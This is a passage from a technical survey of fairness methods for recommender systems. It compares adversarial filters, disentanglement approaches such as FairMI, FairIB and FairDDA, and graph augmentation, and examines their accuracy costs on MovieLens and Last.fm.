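Here $\hat r_{uv}=f_u\cdot f_v$ is the predicted rating, and $D(x_u\mid f_u)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the user's true gender. The first sum rewards accurate ratings. The discriminator is trained to maximize the second sum, and the filters are trained to minimize it. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much accuracy can be traded for hiding the attribute, and setting $\lambda=0$ removes the fairness requirement. Wu and colleagues used 0.1 on MovieLens and 0.2 on Lastfm-360K.

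If a discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a woman's true gender, she contributes $\ln 0.9=-0.11$ to its log-likelihood. Once the embeddings hold no gender information, the discriminator's best strategy is to predict a 28.3 per cent chance of "woman" for every MovieLens user, which gives an average of −0.60. The filters cannot push a well-trained discriminator below that level, because it can always use the overall share. Bose and Hamilton note, however, that with a very large $\lambda$ the filter may reach this level by returning the same embedding for everybody, which is useless for recommendation.

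### Leakage and rating error in the original experiments

Wu and colleagues tested FairGo on MovieLens-1M and on Lastfm-360K, whose play counts they converted to ratings from 1 to 5. Their base models were matrix factorisation and LR-GCCF, a graph model close to LightGCN. They replaced LR-GCCF's ranking loss with a rating-prediction loss. They measured accuracy by RMSE, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better.

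| Data and base model | Hidden attribute | Leakage, before → after | RMSE, before → after | Change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, graph model | Gender | AUC 0.704 → 0.504 | 0.856 → 0.907 | +5.9% |
| MovieLens, graph model | Age | F1 0.422 → 0.314 | 0.856 → 0.905 | +5.7% |
| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | Gender | AUC 0.662 → 0.504 | 0.868 → 0.915 | +5.4% |
| Lastfm, graph model | Gender | AUC 0.570 → 0.535 | 0.703 → 0.707 | +0.5% |
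| Lastfm, graph model | Age | F1 0.472 → 0.467 | 0.703 → 0.706 | +0.4% |
| Lastfm, matrix factorisation | Gender | AUC 0.551 → 0.543 | 0.711 → 0.710 | −0.2% |

F1 here is the share of users whose age band the classifier predicts correctly. On MovieLens, FairGo removed almost all the gender information that the classifier could find, and rating error rose by nearly 6 per cent. Hiding gender, age and occupation together raised the error by 7.3 per cent. The losses on Lastfm were small, but FairGo also hid less there. The music embeddings revealed little about gender to begin with, FairGo removed only about half of that, and age leakage hardly changed.

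A more elaborate version of FairGo passes the first- and second-order neighbourhoods through a small neural network instead of averaging the first-order neighbourhood. On MovieLens this reduced both the leakage and the loss of accuracy, with an AUC of 0.501 and an RMSE increase of 5.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues also ran Bose and Hamilton's filters on the same data and found slightly more leakage (0.518) and a higher RMSE (0.920) than with FairGo. In Bose and Hamilton's own MovieLens experiment, the combined filters cut the gender AUC from 0.712 to 0.511 but raised RMSE from 0.865 to 1.01, an increase of 17 per cent, although they describe it as roughly 10 per cent.

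None of these percentages can be read as a loss of recall or NDCG, because predictions with a lower RMSE can still rank items worse. Suppose a user would give two films 5 and 4 stars. Predictions of 4 and 3 rank the films correctly with an RMSE of 1, while predictions of 4.4 and 4.5 rank them in the wrong order with an RMSE of 0.55.

The size of the increase also depends heavily on the base model. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) reran FairGo with its developers' code but split the data differently. Their untreated graph model had an RMSE of 0.895 on MovieLens, compared with 0.856 for Wu and colleagues. With this weaker base model, hiding gender lowered the error by 0.3 per cent and hiding age raised it by 1.5 per cent. On a Last.fm sample of only 268 users, FairGo cut the error by 20 per cent, from 1.609 to 1.283. The untreated graph model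 was the least accurate of all the models on that sample, and even with FairGo its error was higher than that of almost every other untreated model. Such a gain probably comes from the extra training that the filters provide and has little to do with fairness.

### Why hiding gender removes information about taste

Gender leaks from embeddings because it correlates with what people choose. Xu and colleagues describe men in MovieLens as leaning towards action and science fiction, and give drama and romance as examples of women's interests that a model may overlook. An exaggerated example shows what a filter has to give up. Suppose 80 per cent of women want a romance and the rest an action film, with the shares reversed for men. The system recommends one film to each user, whose embedding records which genre to recommend, and 71.7 per cent of users are men, as in MovieLens.

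| System | Women who get what they want | Men who get what they want | All users | Gender AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Action film for everyone | 20% | 80% | 63% | 0.50 |
| Wrong genre for 30% of each group | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |
| Wrong genre for 60% of women | 40% | 100% | 83% | 0.50 |

Without a filter, everyone gets the film they want, but a classifier that predicts "woman" for romance and "man" for action has an AUC of 0.80. To lower the AUC to 0.5, the system must recommend romances to equal shares of women and men, which requires giving some people a film they don't want.

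If the embedding contains only information about taste, a filter can't do better than showing everyone an action film. The last two systems treat men and women with the same taste differently, so their filters can hide gender in the new embedding only if the original contains other clues to it.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no algorithm can escape this loss. Let $Y=1$ mean that a user wants a romance, and let $\text{Err}$ be the share of a group for whom the prediction is wrong. If the system predicts $Y=1$ equally often for both groups, then

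$$\text{Err}_{\text{women}}+\text{Err}_{\text{men}}\;\ge\;\big|P(Y=1\mid\text{women})-P(Y=1\mid\text{men})\big|$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The last two systems in the table reach this minimum, while the errors of the one that shows everyone an action film sum to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The bound holds because, if predictions are wrong for a share $\varepsilon$ of women, the share of women predicted to want a romance can differ from 80 per cent by at most $\varepsilon$, and the same holds for men and their 20 per cent. Since the two predicted shares must be equal, the two errors must sum to at least 0.6, so at least one group has an error of 0.3 or more. Allowing the predicted shares to differ lowers the minimum by the permitted difference, so a difference of 0.2 would reduce it to 0.4.

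Zhao and Gordon also used adversarial training on US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women earned that much.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference in predicted shares | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.106 |
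| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.112 |

Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 removed five sixths of the difference in predicted shares and raised the error by 0.009. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased the error by almost four times as much and barely reduced the difference further. The final sum of errors, 0.360, was about twice the theoretical minimum of 0.169 at that level of parity, so this lower bound predicts the actual loss poorly.

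The theorem's minimum is an even poorer forecast for recommendation, because the theorem covers a single yes-or-no prediction and gives both groups equal weight, while overall NDCG weights them by size. One can apply the theorem to each film separately, but most users never choose any given film. If 5 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women choose a film, the minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates is 0.03, and a model that predicts that nobody will choose it already has a sum of 0.07.

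Longer lists also reduce the conflict. If everybody in the example gets an action film followed by a romance, the lists are identical and recall is still perfect, but NDCG@2 falls to 0.86 because 37 per cent of users find their film in second place. Only the direction of the effect carries over to ranking. The more the groups' tastes differ, the more accuracy a filter must lose, especially at the top of the list.

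### Low leakage and the utility gap

In the romance example, the system served men and women equally well until it hid their gender. Giving 60 per cent of women the wrong genre hides gender perfectly but creates a utility gap of 60 percentage points. Of the three gender-neutral systems, this one loses the least overall accuracy because women are the smaller group. Minimising average error while hiding gender therefore favours placing the errors on the minority.

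Zhao and Gordon show that hiding group membership leads to similar error rates across groups if the best prediction for a person is nearly the same whichever group they belong to and the data contain little noise. Neither condition is a safe assumption for films. In the census experiment, the difference in error rates stayed near 0.11 however strong the adversary was.

FairGo's record on the utility gap is similar. In the 2022 re-run by Boratto and colleagues, the difference in RMSE between men and women on MovieLens fell from 0.038 to 0.034, while the difference between age groups grew from 0.040 to 0.044. They did not report leakage, so their filters may have hidden less than the original ones. Wu and colleagues found that FairGo gave the smallest gender differences of the methods they compared, but they computed the differences film by film and then averaged them. Such an average can fall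 while the overall gap stays the same, because errors that favour men on one film and women on another cancel out in the overall figure.

Published leakage scores may understate the real leakage. Vassøy and colleagues tested on users the model had never seen and got scores no lower than about 0.6 on MovieLens. They offer two explanations for published scores near 0.5. The filter can learn each training user's gender and remove it user by user, which does not work for new users, or the classifier that measures leakage can overfit and do no better than chance. The first explanation fits FairGo's experiments, where every user had ratings in both the training and test data.

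Wu and colleagues also measured leakage with a linear classifier, which misses information stored in more complicated ways. In a word-embedding experiment in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier still recovered gender with 96 per cent accuracy after a linear method was used to try to erase it. Bose and Hamilton's test was stricter in this respect because they trained a new neural network as large as the discriminator.

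### Methods that have replaced the filters

Adversarial filters are hard to train. Vassøy and colleagues left theirs out of several experiments because it was so sensitive to the data and settings. Many later methods use disentanglement, which splits each user's embedding into two parts. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Training maximises what the first part reveals about the sensitive attribute, minimises what the two parts reveal about each other, and makes the second part as informative as possible about the user's choices. The recommender then uses only the second part. Xu and colleagues instead alter the data. They compare an ordinary model with a debiased one to identify which edges to remove from the interaction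 graph.

*FedAU2* (2025) still uses adversarial training, with the same minimax objective, for federated recommenders, which train without collecting everyone's data in one place. It replaces the alternating updates with gradient reversal, in which a layer between the embedding and the discriminator flips the sign of the gradient passed back to the embedding. A single update therefore improves the discriminator and makes user attributes harder to infer from the embedding.

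*Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) addresses the choice of $\lambda$, which FairGo fixes before training. Its method, Cofair, adds a small module for each of several fairness levels to a base model such as LightGCN and trains them all in one run, so an operator can change the level afterwards. A penalty discourages any user's gender from becoming easier to guess as the level rises. The paper's proof implies that the groups' average predicted scores can differ by no more than the best possible discriminator's advantage over guessing. A real discriminator may perform worse than the best possible one, in which case the guarantee fails.

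Evaluation has also changed. *LEGO* (2025), which hides several attributes at once, reports both NDCG@10 on LightGCN and an attacker's success rate at guessing those attributes, so its accuracy results measure the quality of the ranked list that users see.

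## What ten fairness methods cost on the same LightGCN model

Papers on fairness methods differ in their base models, data splits and accuracy metrics, so the accuracy losses they report are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues tested ten methods, including their own FairDDA, on the same LightGCN base model. They used gender as the sensitive attribute and averaged results over ten runs on MovieLens-1M and the reduced Lastfm-360K (LastFM below). They measured fairness by list parity (DP) and its counterpart for relevant items (EO). Lower values mean that men and women get more similar recommendations.

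### Accuracy and list parity

The percentages in brackets are changes from untreated LightGCN.

| MovieLens-1M | Approach | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 | DP@10 | EO@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | none | 0.2018 | 0.1511 | 0.2919 | 0.3609 |
| FairGo | adversarial | 0.1822 (−9.7%) | 0.1336 (−11.6%) | 0.2728 (−6.5%) | 0.3382 (−6.3%) |
| FDA | synthetic data | 0.1873 (−7.2%) | 0.1419 (−6.1%) | 0.2637 (−9.7%) | 0.3443 (−4.6%) |
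| FairRec | adversarial | 0.1950 (−3.4%) | 0.1472 (−2.6%) | 0.1536 (−47.4%) | 0.2590 (−28.2%) |
| BP | penalty in the loss | 0.1961 (−2.8%) | 0.1422 (−5.9%) | 0.2097 (−28.2%) | 0.3047 (−15.6%) |
| Adv | adversarial | 0.1963 (−2.7%) | 0.1469 (−2.8%) | 0.1532 (−47.5%) | 0.2694 (−25.4%) |
| FairGNN | adversarial | 0.1964 (−2.7%) | 0.1466 (−3.0%) | 0.1472 (−49.6%) | 0.2608 (−27.7%) |
| FairIB | separation | 0.2001 (−0.8%) | 0.1505 (−0.4%) | 0.1405 (−51.9%) | 0.2038 (−43.5%) |
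| FairMI | separation | 0.2128 (+5.5%) | 0.1586 (+5.0%) | 0.1337 (−54.2%) | 0.2228 (−38.3%) |
| FairCoRe | separation | 0.2136 (+5.8%) | 0.1591 (+5.3%) | 0.1225 (−58.0%) | 0.1983 (−45.1%) |
| FairDDA | augmentation and separation | 0.2138 (+5.9%) | 0.1601 (+6.0%) | 0.1183 (−59.5%) | 0.1833 (−49.2%) |

| LastFM | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 | DP@10 | EO@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.1971 | 0.1572 | 0.2860 | 0.3508 |
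| FairGo | 0.1693 (−14.1%) | 0.1371 (−12.8%) | 0.2626 (−8.2%) | 0.3282 (−6.4%) |
| FDA | 0.1703 (−13.6%) | 0.1362 (−13.4%) | 0.2294 (−19.8%) | 0.3017 (−14.0%) |
| BP | 0.1863 (−5.5%) | 0.1484 (−5.6%) | 0.2201 (−23.0%) | 0.3012 (−14.1%) |
| FairGNN | 0.1879 (−4.7%) | 0.1501 (−4.5%) | 0.1372 (−52.0%) | 0.2690 (−23.3%) |
| Adv | 0.1887 (−4.3%) | 0.1499 (−4.6%) | 0.1382 (−51.7%) | 0.2682 (−23.5%) |
| FairRec | 0.1892 (−4.0%) | 0.1505 (−4.3%) | 0.1397 (−51.2%) | 0.2700 (−23.0%) |
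| FairIB | 0.1892 (−4.0%) | 0.1512 (−3.8%) | 0.1321 (−53.8%) | 0.2319 (−33.9%) |
| FairMI | 0.1976 (+0.3%) | 0.1576 (+0.3%) | 0.1312 (−54.1%) | 0.2402 (−31.5%) |
| FairCoRe | 0.1989 (+0.9%) | 0.1574 (+0.1%) | 0.1219 (−57.4%) | 0.2316 (−34.0%) |
| FairDDA | 0.2001 (+1.5%) | 0.1569 (−0.2%) | 0.1023 (−64.2%) | 0.2117 (−39.7%) |

The median method lowers NDCG by 2.7 per cent on MovieLens and 4.1 per cent on LastFM. Seven of the ten methods reduce accuracy on both datasets, and the other three improve it on both.

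In these results, methods that improve parity more do not always lose more accuracy. FairGo and FDA lose the most accuracy and improve list parity the least, while FairGNN halves DP on MovieLens while losing 2.7 per cent of its accuracy. A trade-off does appear within a single method, FairDDA, whose accuracy generally fell when Xu and colleagues raised the weight on its main fairness term.

### Penalties, synthetic data and separation

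Four of the methods train against a discriminator. Adv is Bose and Hamilton's set of filters, and FairGo extends this approach to the user's neighbourhood in the graph. FairRec also requires the embedding used for recommendation to be orthogonal to one that carries gender information. FairGNN adds a covariance constraint and can estimate gender for users who have not stated it.

BP has no discriminator. It follows Yao and Huang (2017), who proposed in *Beyond Parity* to add a measure of unfairness to the training loss, so that the model pays for unfair predictions as it pays for inaccurate ones. One of their measures, value unfairness, compares the average prediction error for women ($W$) and men ($M$) on each of $n$ items:

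$$U_{\text{val}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\big(\bar y_{W,j}-\bar r_{W,j}\big)-\big(\bar y_{M,j}-\bar r_{M,j}\big)\Big|$$

Here $\bar y$ is a group's average predicted rating for the item and $\bar r$ its average true rating. If a system predicts women's ratings half a point too low and men's half a point too high, value unfairness is 1. A second measure, absolute unfairness, ignores the direction of the errors and would be 0 in this case. A third counts only underestimates, and a fourth only overestimates. Yao and Huang found that penalizing one kind of unfairness reduced it without much loss of accuracy, but could increase another kind. Xu and colleagues do not specify which penalty they used for BP. None of the four measures targets list parity, which may be why BP improves DP much less than most of the other methods.

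FDA, introduced in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Data Augmentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), trains the recommender on a mixture of real and synthetic interactions. It works with any embedding-based recommender and does not require choosing a fairness metric in advance. According to Xu and colleagues, FDA assumes that men and women have similar preferences and generates matching interactions for users of different gender with similar histories. They blame this assumption for FDA's losses, because a synthetic record can contain choices the user would never make. *FairDgcl* (2024) raises the same objection to synthetic data in general.

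The size of FDA's loss is doubtful, however. On LastFM, its NDCG is 13.6 per cent below LightGCN's at a cut-off of 10, 3.0 per cent below at 20 and 12.3 per cent below at 30. No other method's loss fluctuates like this across cut-offs, so the figures may come from different runs.

FairMI, FairIB and FairCoRe use disentanglement to separate gender from taste. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Representation Learning for Recommendation*, introduced FairMI, which gives each user an embedding $s$ that is rich in gender information and an embedding $z$ that the recommender uses. In simplified form, training minimises

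$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BPR}}+\beta\,I(z;s)-\gamma\,I(z;R\mid s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $R$ stands for the user's interactions. The $\beta$ term removes gender information, and the $\gamma$ term keeps whatever else the interactions reveal about the user. Neither quantity can be computed exactly for embeddings of this kind, so the method uses an upper bound for the $\beta$ term and a lower bound for the $\gamma$ term.

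The lower bound is a contrastive loss. It rewards the model when a user's $z$, plus a small share of $s$, resembles that user's embedding in a pre-trained recommender more than it resembles other users' embeddings. Those other users all have a similar gender signal, so gender helps little in telling them apart, and $z$ has to carry information about individual taste.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation via Information Bottleneck Principle*, replace the estimate of mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Their method, FairIB, looks at every pair of users in a batch of $m$ and checks whether users with similar embeddings also tend to have similar gender vectors:

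$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_aHK_bH)}{(m-1)^2},\qquad k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The matrix $K_a$ holds the similarity $k$ between each pair of embeddings, $K_b$ holds the similarity between the corresponding gender vectors, and $H$ subtracts the averages. In an example with two women and two men, where each pair counts as either similar (1) or dissimilar (0), HSIC is 0.44 if the embeddings form one cluster of women and one of men. It is 0 if each cluster holds one woman and one man. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage clusters of users with similar taste, as long as each cluster has the same mix of women and men.

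FairIB applies HSIC to each user's embedding and graph neighbourhood, without an adversary. Protecting age as well as gender barely changed its NDCG on MovieLens (0.2002 against 0.2003), whereas Adv's accuracy loss grew from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent. Strengthening the penalty on user embeddings at first improved fairness and reduced accuracy somewhat, but beyond a certain point both got worse.

FairCoRe also uses mutual information. It builds a counterfactual version of each user with a different gender and trains the final embedding not to depend on which version is real.

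### FairDDA step by step

FairDDA combines HSIC with graph augmentation. Xu and colleagues first train two sets of embeddings, one with ordinary LightGCN and one to predict gender. In the main phase, they train a third, debiased set and use it to make the recommendations.

The method begins by looking for sensitive edges in the interaction graph. For each film a user has chosen, it takes the predicted score (between 0 and 1) and subtracts the user's average score over all her chosen films. It does this with the ordinary embeddings, which gives $\Delta^{p}$, and with the debiased ones, which gives $\Delta^{d}$. A film whose relative score falls after debiasing is suspect, and its edge gets a lower value of

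$$p_{uv}=\min\!\big(1,\ \exp(\Delta^{d}_{uv}-\Delta^{p}_{uv})\big)$$

In the formulas, this is the probability of keeping the edge, although Xu and colleagues call it the probability of pruning it. The model draws a 1 with probability $p_{uv}$ and a 0 otherwise, then multiplies the edge by the result. If a film scores 0.2 above the user's average before debiasing and 0.1 below it afterwards, then $p_{uv}=e^{-0.3}=0.74$, and the edge stays in the augmented graph about three times out of four. Every edge has some chance of staying, since $p_{uv}$ cannot fall below $e^{-2}=0.14$.

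Training needs a smooth approximation to this random draw. The published formula keeps an edge with probability $1-e^{-p}$, which is only 63 per cent when $p=1$. If the code follows the formula, FairDDA also drops more than a third of the edges it scores as harmless.

Feature masking works on individual positions in the embedding. A small neural network compares the debiased embedding $x^d$ with the gender embedding $x^b$ and gives each position a value $f$, which is meant to be low where the position carries gender information. The augmented embedding is $x^a=x^d(1+f)$. Because $f$ lies between 0.37 and 1, the multiplier ranges from 1.37 for the most sensitive position to 2 for the least sensitive, so the method changes the relative weight of positions but doesn't remove any of them.

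The augmented embeddings then pass through the pruned graph, and the HSIC term penalises any dependence between them and the gender embeddings. Two further losses protect accuracy. A reconstruction loss requires the augmented embeddings to rank the films in the original graph correctly, including those whose edges the method has dropped. A contrastive loss pulls each user's debiased embedding towards her own augmented embedding and away from other users' embeddings, and it does the same for items. With the best weights on MovieLens, the total is

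$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BPR}}+1\cdot\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}+0.1\cdot\mathcal L_{\text{contrastive}}+30\cdot\text{HSIC}(x^a,x^b)$$

Xu and colleagues also trained versions of FairDDA with one component missing:

| Version | MovieLens: NDCG | Recall | DP | LastFM: NDCG | Recall | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.2018 | 0.1511 | 0.2919 | 0.1971 | 0.1572 | 0.2860 |
| FairDDA without HSIC | 0.2156 | 0.1741 | 0.2462 | 0.2073 | 0.1688 | 0.2235 |
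| FairDDA without edge pruning | 0.2140 | 0.1606 | 0.1251 | 0.1980 | 0.1571 | 0.1042 |
| FairDDA without feature masking | 0.2073 | 0.1563 | 0.1291 | 0.2004 | 0.1574 | 0.1163 |
| Full FairDDA | 0.2138 | 0.1601 | 0.1183 | 0.2001 | 0.1569 | 0.1023 |

HSIC accounts for most of the improvement in parity. Edge pruning, the only component that changes the graph, adds very little. Without it, FairDDA would still achieve 96 per cent of its reduction in DP on MovieLens and 99 per cent on LastFM. Feature masking improves parity slightly more than edge pruning does, and it raises NDCG by 3 per cent on MovieLens but not on LastFM.

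### Why some methods beat the base model

FairMI, FairCoRe and FairDDA are all more accurate than LightGCN, although removing gender information should not itself improve accuracy. For FairMI and FairDDA, the ablations suggest that the gain comes from the added contrastive and reconstruction losses. Plain LightGCN is trained only with the BPR loss, and the extra losses let the model learn more from the same data. An operator could add such losses without trying to improve fairness.

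The tests that remove one component can separate the two effects. The table gives NDCG@10 for each stage. FairMI's figures come from Zhao and colleagues, whose LightGCN scored slightly higher.

| Method and data | LightGCN | With accuracy losses only | With fairness term too | Change from LightGCN | Change from accuracy-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMI, MovieLens | 0.2025 | 0.2139 | 0.2128 | +5.1% | −0.5% |
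| FairDDA, MovieLens | 0.2018 | 0.2156 | 0.2138 | +5.9% | −0.8% |
| FairDDA, LastFM | 0.1971 | 0.2073 | 0.2001 | +1.5% | −3.5% |

Every gain becomes a loss when measured against the accuracy-only versions. FairDDA's losses are larger by recall, at 8.0 per cent on MovieLens and 7.0 per cent on LastFM. Oddly, HSIC lowers recall on MovieLens by ten times as much as it lowers NDCG, although full FairDDA improves on LightGCN by about the same percentage on both metrics. Someone should repeat that run before relying on either figure.

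Zhao and colleagues also tested FairMI's fairness term without the contrastive loss, and NDCG fell 3.3 per cent below LightGCN's. With the contrastive loss, it fell only 0.5 per cent, probably because this loss restores information about taste that the fairness term removes along with gender. Xie and colleagues got a similar result when they compared FairIB with a version of FairMI that lacked its self-supervised loss, which they removed on the grounds that it serves only to improve accuracy. That version fell below LightGCN by 2.0 per cent on MovieLens and 4.2 per cent on LastFM.

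The right baseline for measuring lost accuracy is the same model with all its accuracy-related loss terms kept and its fairness weight set to zero. For FairDDA, the version without HSIC comes closest, but it is not quite neutral. It still prunes edges and reweights features, and its DP is 16 per cent below LightGCN's on MovieLens and 22 per cent below on LastFM. LightGCN with a contrastive loss and randomly dropped edges would be a cleaner baseline, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. They also give no such breakdown for FairCoRe, so its gain remains unexplained.

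The comparison with plain LightGCN is still useful to an operator who runs LightGCN today, who can expect similar or better accuracy after switching to FairDDA. But the operator could improve accuracy more by adopting only the loss functions that target accuracy, and the difference between the two results is the accuracy given up for fairness.

### Who ran the competing methods

Xu and colleagues had an interest in their own method, FairDDA, outperforming the others. They describe a search over 125 combinations of settings for FairDDA but no such search for the other methods. If the other methods were less well tuned, the table overstates how much accuracy they lose.

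Xu and colleagues probably copied many of the rival methods' results from earlier papers. At cut-offs of 10 and 30, their figures for LightGCN, BP, Adv, FairRec, FairGo and FairGNN match those of Xie and colleagues to four decimal places on both datasets, and their FairMI figures match those of Zhao and colleagues. Independent runs would almost never agree so exactly. If the results were copied, earlier teams tuned these methods while promoting FairIB and FairMI. At a cut-off of 20, Xu and colleagues' LastFM figures for BP and Adv match Zhao and colleagues' results for matrix factorisation, not LightGCN, so the figures at 10 are safer to use.

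Some details are reassuring. FairIB's scores differ slightly from those originally reported, which suggests a fresh run, and the NDCG values agree to within half a per cent. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain FairGo's poor results, because Le Wu co-authored the papers on FairGo, FairMI and FairIB. FairCoRe shares three authors with FairDDA, so it was probably tested fairly. It is also the closest rival, with an NDCG of 0.2136 on MovieLens against 0.2138 for FairDDA.

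Xu and colleagues repeated the MovieLens comparison with occupation, which has 21 categories, as the sensitive attribute. FairDDA again had the highest NDCG, 6.6 per cent above LightGCN. The fairness gains are impossible to judge because the DP and EO values for untreated LightGCN are identical to those in the gender comparison, which is almost certainly a copying error.

### Whether men and women should get the same lists

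These accuracy losses all come from making different groups' recommendation lists more similar, and researchers disagree about whether that similarity is worth the loss. Yao and Huang argue that demographic parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. They say that preferences in recommendation do vary with gender, so enforcing parity may seriously damage quality.

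Xu and colleagues write that a system is unfair if groups get systematically different recommendations "despite similar preferences". DP does not test for this, because it compares all women with all men, whatever they like. EO is meant to account for preferences, but the form used here also penalises differences in taste. Suppose 40 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women like an action film, the shares are reversed for a romance, and the system recommends each film to exactly the people who like it. Equal opportunity in its usual sense holds, because people who like a film are equally likely to get it whatever their gender. But Xu and colleagues divide the hits by the size of the whole group, not by the number of people in it who like the film. This gives an EO of 0.28 (with base-2 logarithms), although 0 is meant to be ideal.

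The best argument for list parity is that recorded choices can differ from preferences. Yao and Huang themselves describe how women who are rarely recommended science and engineering courses rarely rate them, so the system never learns which women would enjoy them. Differences between the groups' lists can then perpetuate past exclusion. Offline tests would also overstate the accuracy lost to parity here, because they count untried items as misses.

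This argument is more persuasive for courses and jobs than for films, where different lists do little harm if people enjoy them. Parity is still a common target. Chen, Chen and Zhao made it the central fairness notion of their 2026 method, although they define it as a difference in average predicted scores.

For films and music, it matters more whether both groups get good recommendations, but Xu and colleagues do not report NDCG by gender. FairDDA's overall gain of 0.012 on MovieLens could mean that both groups benefit, but it could also come from a gain of 0.020 for men and a loss of 0.008 for women, since 71.7 per cent of the users are men.

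### A fairness penalty with results for each gender

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, do report accuracy by gender for LightGCN with and without a fairness penalty. They compute the training loss separately for men and women and add the difference to the total:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fair}}=\mathcal L+\lambda\,\big|\mathcal L_{\text{men}}-\mathcal L_{\text{women}}\big|$$

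They set $\lambda=5$ and tested on MovieLens-1M and a small Last.fm sample with 319 men and 220 women. Precision in the table is the share of the 50 recommended items that are relevant. The rows for both groups together are averages weighted by group size, calculated from the published figures.

| Data and group | NDCG@50, LightGCN | With penalty | Precision@50, LightGCN | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
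| MovieLens, men | 0.0606 | 0.0617 (+1.8%) | 0.0202 | 0.0195 (−3.5%) |
| MovieLens, women | 0.0587 | 0.0608 (+3.6%) | 0.0181 | 0.0175 (−3.3%) |
| MovieLens, both | 0.0601 | 0.0614 (+2.3%) | 0.0196 | 0.0189 (−3.4%) |
| Last.fm, men | 0.2601 | 0.2374 (−8.7%) | 0.1045 | 0.0994 (−4.9%) |
| Last.fm, women | 0.2386 | 0.2387 (0.0%) | 0.0870 | 0.0903 (+3.8%) |
| Last.fm, both | 0.2513 | 0.2379 (−5.3%) | 0.0974 | 0.0957 (−1.7%) |

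On MovieLens, the penalty halves the NDCG gap between the two groups and raises NDCG for both. Precision falls for both, so the lists contain fewer relevant films, and NDCG probably rises because those films appear higher in the lists.

On Last.fm, the penalty cuts the NDCG gap from 0.0215 to 0.0013, but only because men's score falls. Women gain almost nothing, so by NDCG this is levelling down. By precision, women gain 3.8 per cent and men lose 4.9 per cent, which looks more like a transfer from men to women. The sample includes only 220 women, so their gain in precision could also be chance.

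## Adding edges to the graph for the worse-served group

FairDDA, by Xu and colleagues, drops edges from the interaction graph, but this step contributed little to its results. Other methods add edges. If women get worse film recommendations than men, for example, a method can add edges between women and films they have not chosen. This changes which neighbours a graph model averages over when it computes the women's embeddings. *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to learn which edges to add, with the aim of reducing the utility gap rather than achieving list parity. In 2024 the same team tested the method on nine graph models and five datasets in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*.

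### Learning which edges to add

The method adds edges to the graph of a fully trained recommender but keeps the model's weights fixed. In LightGCN, these weights are the initial embeddings.

A single new edge can change the scores in the small graph with Ada, Ben and Cleo. Suppose Cleo has chosen a fourth film, S, as well as R, and S starts with the same embedding as R. After two layers, Ben's score is 0.30 for P and 0 for R. Adding an edge between Ben and S raises his score for R to 0.21 and lowers his score for P to 0.21, without any retraining, because he now shares a film with Cleo. Cleo's embedding also shrinks, from (0, 1.14) to (0, 0.99), because LightGCN gives less weight to each edge of a film that has more neighbours. Her ranking of the films stays the same here, but in a large graph such side effects can change the recommendations of people who received no new edges.

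Boratto and colleagues sort each user's choices by time and use the first 70 per cent for training, the next 10 per cent for validation and the last 20 per cent for testing. They treat the group with the lower NDCG on the validation items as disadvantaged, and only its members can receive new edges. On MovieLens-1M, women are the disadvantaged gender, and the 1,709 women and 3,706 films form 6.3 million possible pairs.

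The method gives each candidate edge a number $\hat p_{ui}$, and these numbers together form the selection vector. An edge joins the graph when the sigmoid of its number reaches 0.5. Every number starts at −5, where the sigmoid is 0.007, so the first graph is the original one. The method then lowers the following loss step by step, adjusting only the selection vector:

$$\mathcal L=\left(\widetilde{\text{NDCG}}(G_D)-\widetilde{\text{NDCG}}(G_A)\right)^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{1+d},\qquad d=\sum_{i,j}\left(\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}\right)^2$$

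The first term is the squared utility gap on the validation items. Its tilde marks a smooth approximation of NDCG, since the real score changes only in jumps, when two items swap places. The second term penalises distance from the original graph. $A$ is the table of existing edges, $\tilde A$ is the table with the new ones, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each step recomputes all recommendations with the current graph and remeasures the gap. The process ends after 800 steps, or earlier if the gap stops shrinking, and keeps the graph with the smallest gap.

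The distance penalty does little to limit the number of edges. Each new edge appears twice in the table, so the penalty is 0.17 for one edge and 0.25 for a thousand. A gap of 0.017, about the size of LightGCN's on MovieLens, adds only 0.0003 to the loss when squared. By the formula alone, the original graph would therefore be best. The method probably adds edges anyway because it selects the final graph by its gap rather than its total loss.

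A search over millions of pairs can also go wrong, so sampling rules narrow it down. The 2024 version uses six:

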